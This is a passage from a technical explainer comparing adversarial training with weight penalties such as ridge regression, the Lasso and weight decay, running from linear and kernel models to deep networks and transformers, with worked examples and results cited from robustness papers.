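The expression inside the square is a straight line in a. If ε is below 1, the line slopes down, so the best choice is a = 1, an exact fit. If ε is above 1, it slopes up, so the best choice is a = 0. At ε = 1, every a from 0 to 1 gives the same loss.

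| λ or ε | Ridge regression with penalty λ: a | Adversarial training with budget ε: a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 |

Partial shrinkage does not help against the attack here. At ε = 0.9, the exact fit has a worst-case loss of 0.81, and halving its weights raises that loss to 0.90.

The thresholds for interpolation and for zero weights are both 1 with one point, but they usually differ with more points. For two orthogonal inputs of length 1, with targets 2 and 1, L2 adversarial training fits both targets exactly up to ε = √5/4 ≈ 0.56 and returns zero weights from ε = √5/3 ≈ 0.75. Shrinkage like that of ridge regression happens only between these two values of ε.

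Ribeiro and colleagues observed the sudden change in synthetic data with 60 training points and 200 variables. As the budget fell, the training error under adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. With ridge regression and the Lasso, it declined gradually.

An L2 budget below the threshold gives the same final weights as training without regularisation. Plain gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero weights, also ends at the minimum-L2-norm interpolator, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs. Li and colleagues likewise found that small L2 budgets lead classifiers on separable data to the same maximum-margin boundary as clean training.

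The interpolator's robustness depends on the test attack. If the attack has budget ε in the norm used for training, the root mean squared error rises by at most ε‖w‖, which the interpolator keeps small. For L∞ attacks on a minimum-L2-norm interpolator, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of up to √p, where p is the number of weights. Ridge regression also controls the L2 norm, so it has the same weakness against L∞ attacks.

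Interpolation can also mean fitting noise. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic variables, the Lasso and L∞ adversarial training with well-chosen settings clearly outperformed the minimum-L1-norm interpolator, but the differences shrank as the number of variables grew.

### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

The cross term makes one practical task easier. Suppose the targets come from a linear model plus noise e. To keep the Lasso from fitting the noise, the standard theory requires a penalty above

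λ = 3‖Xᵀe‖∞ / n

If the noise doubles, λ must double too, so a user has to estimate the noise level or try out many values. The corresponding condition for L∞ adversarial training is a budget above

ε = 3‖Xᵀe‖∞ / ‖e‖₁

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required budget stays the same. The cross term adjusts to the noise without a change in ε because its coefficient is 2ε times the average absolute residual, which grows with the noise.

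For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the Lasso penalty should be proportional to σ√(log p / n) and the adversarial budget to √(log p / n). Both choices give error bounds of the same order, but the adversarial budget can be set without knowing σ. The square-root Lasso, which minimises the square root of the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₁, has the same advantage. Taking the root divides the gradient of the squared error by the typical size of the residuals, so the relative strength of the penalty scales with the noise.

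To try this on the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown noise in the formula with random numbers. L∞ adversarial training with the resulting budget performed about as well as a Lasso whose penalty they chose by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out data. This budget is chosen for accuracy on clean data and shrinks as the dataset grows, and a threat model may require a much larger one. Under the assumptions above, the recommended budget exceeds the interpolation threshold once there is enough data, so a budget small enough to reproduce the interpolator is too small to filter out the noise.

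### Weight penalties as adversaries with a shared budget

Research on robust optimisation connected weight penalties with worst-case perturbations before adversarial training became common. In robust regression, an adversary adds a matrix of disturbances to the data matrix X, and the model minimises the largest possible length of the residual vector. The limit on the disturbances determines which penalty appears:

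| Limit on the disturbances | Equivalent method |
|---|---|
| Each row (one training point) has norm at most ε | Adversarial training |
| Each column (one input variable) has L2 norm at most ε | Square-root Lasso |
| The whole matrix has Euclidean length at most ε | Length of the residual vector + ε‖w‖₂ |

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) contains the proof for columns, and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) states the result for the whole matrix. When the budget covers the whole matrix, the adversary can divide it among the training points in proportion to their residuals, which lengthens the residual vector by exactly ε‖w‖₂. Minimising the resulting length gives a ridge solution for some λ, where λ may be zero or infinite in the limit. This equivalence holds for any data, unlike the match between ridge regression and L2 adversarial training.

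The result for columns also explains why the Lasso sets weights to zero. If an adversary can disturb every variable, a weight of size |wⱼ| adds ε|wⱼ| to the worst-case error, so a variable that improves the fit by less than this gets a weight of zero. The review *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) therefore describes sparsity as a consequence of robustness, and the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the same explanation.

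Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a similar equivalence for classification. They let an adversary move the training inputs by a total distance of at most c, divided among the points in any way. If no flat boundary separates the classes, the largest total hinge loss the adversary can cause is

total hinge loss on the clean data + c‖w‖

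When the classes are not separable, every boundary leaves at least one point on the wrong side. That point's hinge loss already rises at its full rate, ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so an adversary with one budget for the whole dataset can do no better than use all of it there. This raises the total loss by ‖w‖ times the budget, so an SVM with a norm penalty is already robust to such an adversary. Adversarial training instead gives each point its own budget, so with 1,000 training points and a budget of c each, the total movement can reach 1,000c.

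If some boundary separates the classes, the adversary may use part of the budget on points whose loss stays at zero, and the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The shared budget resembles the one Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used for logistic regression.

Xu and colleagues argued that giving each point its own full budget is too cautious for random measurement noise, which rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at once. They used this to explain earlier observations that SVMs with a norm penalty often outperform SVMs trained against separate worst-case disturbances when the noise is not adversarial.

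### Kernel methods

Kernel methods apply a linear model to a fixed transformation of the inputs, so their prediction functions can be curved. The prediction is f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is a possibly infinite list of features and the brackets denote an inner product. Kernel ridge regression penalises ‖f‖², the squared norm of f in the feature space.

Xu and colleagues had already extended their SVM result to kernels. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, did the same for adversarial regression by letting the adversary perturb the features instead of the inputs. Because the model is linear in its features, the worst-case error keeps the closed form

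(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

This is an upper bound on the damage from any input change that moves the features by at most ε. The bound can be loose because most points in the feature space do not correspond to any real input.

They solve the problem by repeating kernel ridge regression and updating its settings after each round. In effect, point i receives the weight 1 + ε‖f‖/|rᵢ|, and the ridge penalty becomes

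λ = ε² + ε · (average of |r|) / ‖f‖

In these formulas, unlike with a fixed weight penalty, the adversarial training penalty grows with the residuals, and points that the model already fits well count for more.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on several datasets. The results below are for Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from body measurements. An R² score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

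| Training method | No attack | L2 attack of 0.1 | L∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, default budget | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, L∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Adversarial training with the default budget, which is proportional to 1/√n, matched kernel ridge regression on clean data and did much better under attack. Cross-validation had selected the ridge penalty for clean accuracy, so the comparison leaves open whether a different penalty could have been as robust. Training on input perturbations did surprisingly badly against input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the optimisation caused this, since the inner maximum over inputs has no closed form and is hard to find.

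### Where the equivalence stops

Even for linear classifiers, choosing the right L2 penalty does not generally reproduce adversarial training. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses Gaussian inputs in the limit where the number of training points and the number of variables grow together. Even with the L2 penalty set to minimise clean error, the error still depended on the attack budget used in training. For small budgets, the adversarial loss is approximately the clean loss plus two penalties, one on a norm of the weights and one on its square. The expanded regression loss has the same two terms, but in classification their coefficients depend on the points that the attack pushes across the boundary.

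Two further assumptions fail for deep networks. The closed form requires that an attack of size ε can change the prediction by ε‖w‖ at every input. In a network, the possible change varies between inputs, and no single norm of the weights gives its exact value. The kernel result avoids this problem only because its features are fixed. A network learns its features, so the input changes that fall within a given limit on feature changes would shift during training. Ribeiro and colleagues state that their framework is not intended for neural networks, though they suggest extending it to infinitely wide ones.

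The other assumption is that the penalty and the attack depend on the same weights. This fails once a model has two layers, even without nonlinear functions between them. If a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, an attack of size ε changes the output by up to ε|ab|, but an L2 penalty depends on a² + b². The weights 1 and 1 give the same function, and so the same sensitivity, as the weights 10 and 0.1, but the squared norms are 2 and 100.01 respectively.

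## Deep networks: what weight decay does to sensitivity, and where its control is weak

In the two-layer linear model, |ab| is at most half of a² + b², so small weights guarantee low sensitivity. This also holds for deep networks, but a network with large weights can have low sensitivity too, and low sensitivity alone does not keep the decision boundary far from the data.

### From weights to a limit on sensitivity

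A ReLU network applies D weight matrices in turn, with the function max(0, z) between them. The spectral norm sᵢ of the i-th matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a change of length ε in the input becomes a change of length at most s₁ε after the first layer, s₁s₂ε after the second, and so on. The network's Lipschitz constant K for L2 changes is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms.

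The Euclidean norm eᵢ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which are the matrix's stretch factors along perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so it cannot exceed the Euclidean norm. Since a geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean, this gives

K ≤ s₁s₂⋯s_D ≤ e₁e₂⋯e_D ≤ (‖w‖₂² / D)^(D/2)

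where w contains all the weights. Weight decay acts on the last quantity, while an attack depends on the first.

Each step can loosen the bound a lot. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each spectral norm is 2, so their product is 4, and the product of the Euclidean norms is 4.25. But the layers cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The gap between the two products also grows with width. A 256 × 256 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of 16, so for three such layers the products are 1 and 4,096. ReLU adds more slack by switching off units, and which units it switches off depends on the input. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that the exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard to find, so researchers usually work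 with upper bounds.

Weight decay is also a blunt way to reduce a matrix's spectral norm, because it multiplies all the singular values by the same factor when only the largest determines the norm. It therefore shrinks the directions the classifier needs for its decisions along with the direction that makes the bound large.

### Smaller weights rescale the scores

ReLU has the property that max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c. In a network without biases, multiplying every weight by c therefore multiplies every score by c once per layer, or c^D in total. With three layers and c = 0.8, the scores fall to 0.8³ = 51% of their original values. With ten layers they would fall to 11%. As with a linear classifier, this changes no decision, and an adversary needs the same budget as before. (With biases, the same result requires multiplying the first layer's biases by c, the second layer's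 by c² and so on.)

The smaller scores do change the loss. With more than two classes, networks usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(fᵢ) / (sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes j)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Dividing all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, evens out the probabilities when T is above 1. Reducing the scores to 51% of their original values is the same as setting T to about 1.95.

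Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score leads by 4. Its probability is 98.2% and the loss is 0.018. After the rescaling, the lead is 2.05, the probability is 88.6% and the loss is 0.12. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size one minus that class's probability, so it rises from 0.018 to 0.114. For an example misclassified by the same margin, it falls from 0.982 to 0.886. The misclassified example therefore had 55 times as much influence as the correct one before the rescaling and less than 8 times as much after it. Weight decay thus gives correctly classified examples more influence on where the boundary goes, as it does in linear models.

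Tanay and Griffin extended their linear analysis to deep networks on this basis. Around any input x, a ReLU network is linear, and its score is

f(x) = ‖∇ₓf(x)‖₂ · d(x)

where d(x) is the signed distance to the boundary that this local linear function would have if it continued everywhere. The norm of the input gradient replaces the weight norm as the scale of the loss. Because a small scale again makes training push even correct examples away from the boundary, Tanay and Griffin described strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training.

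The comparison is weaker than in the linear case for two reasons. The scale now varies between inputs, and a single decay coefficient cannot set it separately for each one. More importantly, d(x) equals the distance to the boundary only if the network stays linear all the way there. If the slope changes on the way, the boundary may be much closer than d(x). Tanay and Griffin found that high weight decay made a small digit classifier harder to attack, but in their experience it helped less as models became more non-linear.

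### Which functions have small weights

Rescaling does not move the decision boundary, so weight decay can have a lasting effect on robustness only by favouring some functions over others. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out exactly which functions it favours for networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many hidden units as needed.

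Each hidden unit computes v · max(0, wx + b), a line with one bend. At the bend, the slope changes by |vw|. The unit adds ½(v² + w²) to the penalty, and this is at least |vw|, with equality when v and w have the same magnitude. One can always reach equality by enlarging one weight and shrinking the other, without changing the function. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the bend can be anywhere at no extra cost. The smallest possible penalty for a function f is then its total change of slope, except that a steep function with few bends needs a second term:

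smallest penalty = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral adds up the changes in slope, including sudden ones. The second term accounts for straight lines, which have no bends but still need weights.

Suppose a network is flat except for a spike of height 1 around one mislabelled point, and the spike rises over a distance h and falls over the same distance. The slope goes from 0 to 1/h, then to −1/h and back to 0, and these changes add up to a penalty of 4/h. Narrowing the spike from h = 1 to h = 0.1 therefore raises the penalty from 4 to 40. Weight decay thus discourages a network from fitting isolated points with narrow spikes, which would put a boundary very close to the surrounding data.

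Functions with the same weight norm can differ widely in sensitivity, although the penalty does limit steepness, since the formula implies that |f′(x)| never exceeds it. A zigzag that turns 100 times between slopes of 1 and −1 has a penalty of 200, which is its total change of slope, but its steepest slope, and so its Lipschitz constant, is 1. A straight line with a slope of 100 has the same penalty, because the formula's second term is |100 + 100|, and its Lipschitz constant is 100.

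In the simplest classification problem, the smallest norm puts the boundary as far as possible from both examples. One example, of class −1, is at x = 0 and must score at most −1. The other, of class +1, is at x = 1 and must score at least 1. The score must rise by at least 2 over a distance of 1, so the slope reaches at least 2 somewhere and the penalty is at least 2. The penalty equals 2 only if the slope is 2 everywhere between the examples, which puts the boundary at 0.5.

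With more data, the minimum-norm function is often not unique. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the data points with straight lines achieves the smallest norm among functions that fit the points exactly, provided the slopes beyond the first and last points are well chosen. Other functions can achieve the same norm, because a slope that rises from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty whether it changes at once or gradually. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same 10 points, both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but learned visibly different functions.

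*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) extended the result to several inputs. The total change of slope becomes the L1 norm of a Radon transform, which integrates a function over every flat slice of the input space. Before the transform, a derivative operator called the Laplacian is applied, raised to the power (n + 1)/2 for n inputs. The norm therefore depends on higher derivatives as n grows, and it becomes harder to tell from the norm how steep a small-norm function can be.

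### Linear regions near the data

With several inputs, a ReLU network bends along surfaces that divide the input space into regions, and it is linear within each region. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how densely these surfaces fill the space around the data. They add a little random noise to the biases, measure the expected area of the surfaces per unit of volume near each input, and average over the data to get what they call the local complexity.

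Patel and Montúfar proved that, for a network of fixed depth and width, the local complexity is at most a constant times ‖w‖₂^D. To relate this bound to the strength of weight decay, they used an earlier result that after long training with an L2 penalty of coefficient λ′, the norm ‖w‖₂ is proportional to (log 1/λ′)^(1/D). The bound is then proportional to log(1/λ′). It grows slowly as λ′ shrinks, so reducing λ′ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. The earlier result is for networks smoother than ReLU networks, and Patel and Montúfar present their conclusion as informal.

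Their experiments partly agree with it. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on a subset of MNIST at several strengths of weight decay. Local complexity fell late in training, but earlier when the decay was stronger. Across the runs, the theoretical limit explained about 70% of the variance in final local complexity (R² = 0.697).

It is less certain that having fewer regions makes a network more robust. Patel and Montúfar also measured the average norm of the input gradient over the data, which they call the total variation. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images from unusually large starting weights, the local complexity and the total variation both dropped late in training while robust accuracy rose. With starting weights of the usual size, robust accuracy still rose as the local complexity fell, but the total variation sometimes increased.

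Their theory allows for this. It bounds the total variation by the local complexity times the largest Lipschitz constant of the layers that follow any given layer, plus smaller terms. That Lipschitz constant can grow during training. The number of regions also doesn't measure the slopes inside them, since a linear function has one region however steep it is.

### Small weights without robustness

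With many input dimensions, a network with the smallest possible weights can have a boundary much closer to the data than necessary, unlike in the one-dimensional example. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* proves this for two-layer ReLU networks, and a simplified case shows why.

Take 100 training inputs, 50 from each class, each with length 100 and all perpendicular to one another. Any two of them are 141 apart, so a classifier could in principle resist L2 perturbations of up to about 70. Now look for the two-layer network without biases that has the smallest norm among those with scores of at least 1 on class +1 and at most −1 on class −1. It has only two hidden units:

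f(x) = max(0, p·x) − max(0, q·x)

where p is the sum of the positive training inputs divided by 10,000 and q is the corresponding sum for the negative inputs. On a positive training input, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

To attack a positive example, an adversary can subtract 1% of every positive training input from it and add 1% of every negative one. The first unit falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so the score is zero and the input lies on the boundary. This perturbation combines 100 perpendicular pieces of length 1, so its length is only 10. The same perturbation works for every positive example and, with its sign reversed, for every negative one. With m training inputs of length R, the required length is R/√m, so the network becomes easier to attack as the training set grows.

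A much more robust network exists. Give each training input xᵢ its own hidden unit with a threshold:

f(x) = sum over i of yᵢ · 2 max(0, xᵢ·x / 10,000 − ½)

Each unit outputs 1 on its own training input and 0 on all the others. A perturbation shorter than 50 can neither switch off the correct unit nor switch on another, so the decision cannot change. This network resists perturbations nearly five times as long as the first network does. But it needs 100 separate units where the first network shares two, and its L2 penalty is 2 instead of 0.14, even without counting its biases.

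A stronger L2 penalty does not help in this example. All the training points play the same role, so the penalty lowers all the scores by the same factor, and the boundary stays at a distance of 10 until the weights reach zero. That distance is half the distance between the class centroids, the largest average distance a linear classifier can achieve. Weight decay removes harmful tilt here, as in linear models, but the resulting boundary is no better than the best linear one, and a non-linear boundary could be far more robust.

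The general proof in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) allows inputs that are only nearly perpendicular. They must have squared length d and inner products with one another of at most p in magnitude, where mp is small compared with d. The harmful direction is also the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The proof applies to any network that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the minimum-norm problem, even if that network is not the best solution. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards such networks once it fits all the data, with or without a weak L2 penalty.

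The theorem does not directly describe image classifiers, because natural images are strongly correlated with one another, while random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Good test accuracy does not rule out the problem. If each training input is the centre of a tight cluster, the two-unit network also classifies new points from the clusters correctly, but the same perturbation of length about 10 still makes it misclassify.

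### Normalisation layers break the link

In many modern networks, a layer's output doesn't shrink when its weights do, so an assumption behind the argument from small weights to small scores fails. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's output over a batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. If the weights halve, the output and its standard deviation both halve, so the normalised result is the same. Layer normalisation, common in language models, has the same effect when a layer's whole weight matrix shrinks.

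van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on normalised layers does not favour simpler functions at all, because one can make the penalty as small as one likes by scaling down the weights. The scores, the input gradients and the boundary all stay exactly the same. The product of spectral norms falls, but it no longer says anything about the network's sensitivity. If the first two layers of the three-layer network above were normalised, multiplying all the weights by 0.8 would reduce the scores to 80% instead of 51%, because only the last layer would still affect them.

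Weight decay still changes how such a network trains. Halving the weights of a normalised layer doubles the gradient of the loss with respect to them, since a given change is twice as large relative to the weights. The gradient step is then twice as long and the layer's weight vector w is half as long, so the direction of w changes four times as fast. The effective learning rate is therefore α/‖w‖₂², where α is the nominal learning rate.

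Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing. The loss does not depend on the length of w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w, and every perpendicular step makes w longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. If the gradient has norm G/‖w‖₂, the two effects balance when

2λ‖w‖₂² = α²G² / ‖w‖₂²

where λ is the fraction by which the weights shrink at each step. The effective learning rate is then √(2λ)/G. Quadrupling the decay doubles the rate at which the weights change direction. (van Laarhoven printed a formula in which stronger decay lowers the effective rate, but his expressions for the norm and the rate give the result above.)

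His experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Test error was roughly constant across combinations of learning rate and weight decay that gave the same effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the decay coefficient made almost no difference except at very large values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested the explanation more directly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer network from 73.6% to 77.7%. Nearly all the gain came from applying decay to the normalised layers, where it cannot limit the function. Applying it to the last layer, which is not normalised, made no apparent difference. They then trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled the weights of each normalised layer to match the norm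 of the same layer in a network trained with decay. This reproduced almost all the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to gradient noise. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and a higher effective learning rate amplifies the noise in that estimate. This may lead to a solution where the loss is flatter as a function of the weights. That flatness gives no general reason to expect a smaller input gradient, and the experiments measured only clean accuracy.

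One of their three mechanisms does act on sensitivity to the input, but it depends on the optimiser. K-FAC is a second-order method that divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature. As in AdamW, the division leaves out weight decay, which therefore acts approximately as a penalty weighted by the curvature. In one version of K-FAC, that penalty measures how much the outputs change when all the weights grow in proportion, and in a network without biases the change is D times the output. For a linear network with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, the average squared output is the squared Euclidean norm of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs.

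Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay with K-FAC significantly reduced the norm of the input–output derivatives in non-linear classifiers too. Weight decay raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a network without normalisation from 83.9% to 89.8% under K-FAC, but only from 83.2% to 84.9% under stochastic gradient descent. Part of the gain under K-FAC may come from the third mechanism. K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate for stability, and if the weights grow too large, the constant outweighs the estimate and K-FAC loses its advantage over simpler methods.

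### Limiting spectral norms directly

To keep the Lipschitz constant low, one can limit the spectral norms directly instead of the sum of squared weights. Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with several such constraints. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which shrinks all its singular values. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, reduces singular values near a chosen maximum and leaves small ones almost unchanged.

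The effect of weight decay turned out to depend on the optimiser here as well. Muon, a recent optimiser, adjusts each update so that its spectral norm is at most the learning rate α. If weight decay shrinks the matrix by a fraction αλ′ at each step, the spectral norm cannot settle above the value at which shrinkage and growth cancel:

s = (1 − αλ′)s + α, so s = 1/λ′

A coefficient of 0.1 therefore guarantees a spectral norm of at most 10 if the matrix starts below that value. AdamW doesn't guarantee this, because nothing limits the spectral norm of its updates. In a comparison of 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, weight decay gave both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. Even with Muon, spectral normalisation and capping gave a better tradeoff than weight decay on the image classifiers.

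Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers that had the same clean accuracy, about 45%. One used AdamW with weight decay and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other used Muon with the spectral soft cap and had a bound of 15.2. Under L2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the second classifier's accuracy fell more gradually as the allowed perturbation grew.

Dividing the first network's scores by 501 would remove the difference between the bounds, so that difference is not itself evidence of robustness. The accuracy under attack is better evidence, but the two networks differed in both optimiser and constraint, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Both networks were also weak classifiers.

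Transformers are harder to constrain. Standard self-attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues changed its scaling, replaced the usual sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, and removed the normalisation layers. They then trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

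| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, no constraint | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation, maximum 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap, maximum 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation, maximum 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Making the bound small enough to be useful reduced accuracy by nearly half, and the model that matched the standard design needed four times as much training text. That model's bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, because the bound multiplies from layer to layer whenever the permitted norm is above 1. Yet its largest activation (the highest value at any unit) in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, far below the standard model's. The constraints clearly affected the network's behaviour, since the same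 modified design failed to train without them. Small activations do not establish robustness, though, and for these transformers Newhouse and colleagues reported accuracy, loss and activation size, but not results under attack.

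## Deep networks: what adversarial training does to gradients, curvature and the decision boundary

Weight decay controls a deep network's sensitivity only through bounds that can be very loose, while adversarial training acts on sensitivity directly, but only around the training inputs. When the allowed perturbations are small, adversarial training has nearly the same effect as adding two penalties to the clean loss, one on the input gradient and one on the curvature of the loss.

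### The worst-case loss for a small budget

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

An adversary who considers only the slope makes g·δ as large as possible. As with the weights of a linear classifier, the largest value is ε times the dual norm of g, or ε‖g‖ for short. If v is the direction of this attack, scaled to size one in the attack's norm, then δ = εv and the loss under attack is approximately

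L(x) + ε‖g‖ + ½ε² vᵀHv

The number vᵀHv is the curvature along the attack, the rate at which the slope changes per unit of distance.

Suppose the loss gradient is g = (0.3, −0.1) and ε = 0.1. The L1 norm of g is 0.4, so an L∞ attack raises the loss by 0.040 to first order. The L2 norm is 0.316, so an L2 attack raises it by 0.032 to first order. If the curvature along the L2 attack direction is 20, the second-order term adds ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.10, about three times as much as the gradient term. The linear approximation therefore predicts less than a quarter of the total increase in loss.

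The gradient term penalises steepness of the loss at the training input. As in linear classifiers, this penalty shrinks as correct predictions become more confident. Training can therefore reduce it by making the score less sensitive to the input or by scaling up the scores of correctly classified points. The curvature term penalises a loss that is flat at the training input but becomes steep a short distance away.

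Both terms depend on the loss only within a distance ε of the training inputs. Two networks that give the same scores in that region have the same adversarial loss, however steep either is elsewhere. Adversarial training can still change the function farther away, because the same weights determine the scores everywhere, but the objective does not require it.

A ReLU network's scores bend only at the borders between its linear regions, so researchers measure curvature over a finite distance, by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at a nearby point.

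### Penalising the gradient instead of attacking the input

If the gradient term accounts for most of the damage, penalising the input gradient should work as well as adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They considered training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which to first order adds (ε/2)‖g‖ to the clean loss. For L2 attacks, this is a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 as double backpropagation.

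Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training at many strengths, and then attacked them with PGD. The gradient penalties and the corresponding forms of adversarial training gave nearly identical curves, and PGD training achieved no better tradeoff between accuracy and vulnerability. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across the networks, so penalising one also reduced the other. This suggests some protection against attacks in norms not used in training.

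However, the attacks in this test changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times larger. The gradient term grows with ε and the curvature term with ε², so curvature matters about six times as much relative to the gradient at the usual budget.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared the methods at that larger budget, using a ten-step PGD attack. To measure sensitivity near the data, they also searched around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change, and averaged these ratios.

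| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sensitivity near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |

The gradient penalty made the network almost as insensitive as adversarial training did, but gave only half the robust accuracy. Smaller margins between the class scores would explain this, because low sensitivity protects a decision only in proportion to the margin. Yang and colleagues did not tune each method for its best performance, so a better-tuned gradient penalty might have come closer.

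Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients grow with image size. Networks usually start from random weights whose typical size is 1/√d for a unit with d inputs. The L1 norm of such a unit's weights is about d × 1/√d = √d, so an L∞ attack of a given size can change the unit's output more when the image is larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and the average L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d after training. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged images for an SVM. One likely reason is that an SVM's solution does not depend on its starting weights.

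During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, a network's gradients tend to return to what they were at its random initial weights.

### Curvature around the data

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the second term. They took a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, already trained on CIFAR-10, and trained it on adversarial examples for 20 more epochs. At 100 random test images, they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature along perpendicular directions in input space. Only a few eigenvalues were large before the extra training, which sharply reduced them.

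The change shows up in how much a stronger attack gains over a weaker one. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 4/255:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, FGSM missed most of the damaging perturbations because the gradient changed direction within the perturbation budget. Afterwards the loss was nearly linear within that budget, and a one-step attack did almost as well as a twenty-step one. When the loss is curved, training on FGSM alone can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

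Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculated how curvature affects the distance to the boundary. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the quadratic approximation holds, the shortest L2 perturbation that changes the label has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With ‖g‖ = 0.316, as in the earlier example, and c = 0.1, a linear loss would require a perturbation of length 0.32, but with ν = 20 a length of 0.085 is enough. In the CIFAR-10 network, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, so the bound is fairly tight for the robust network.

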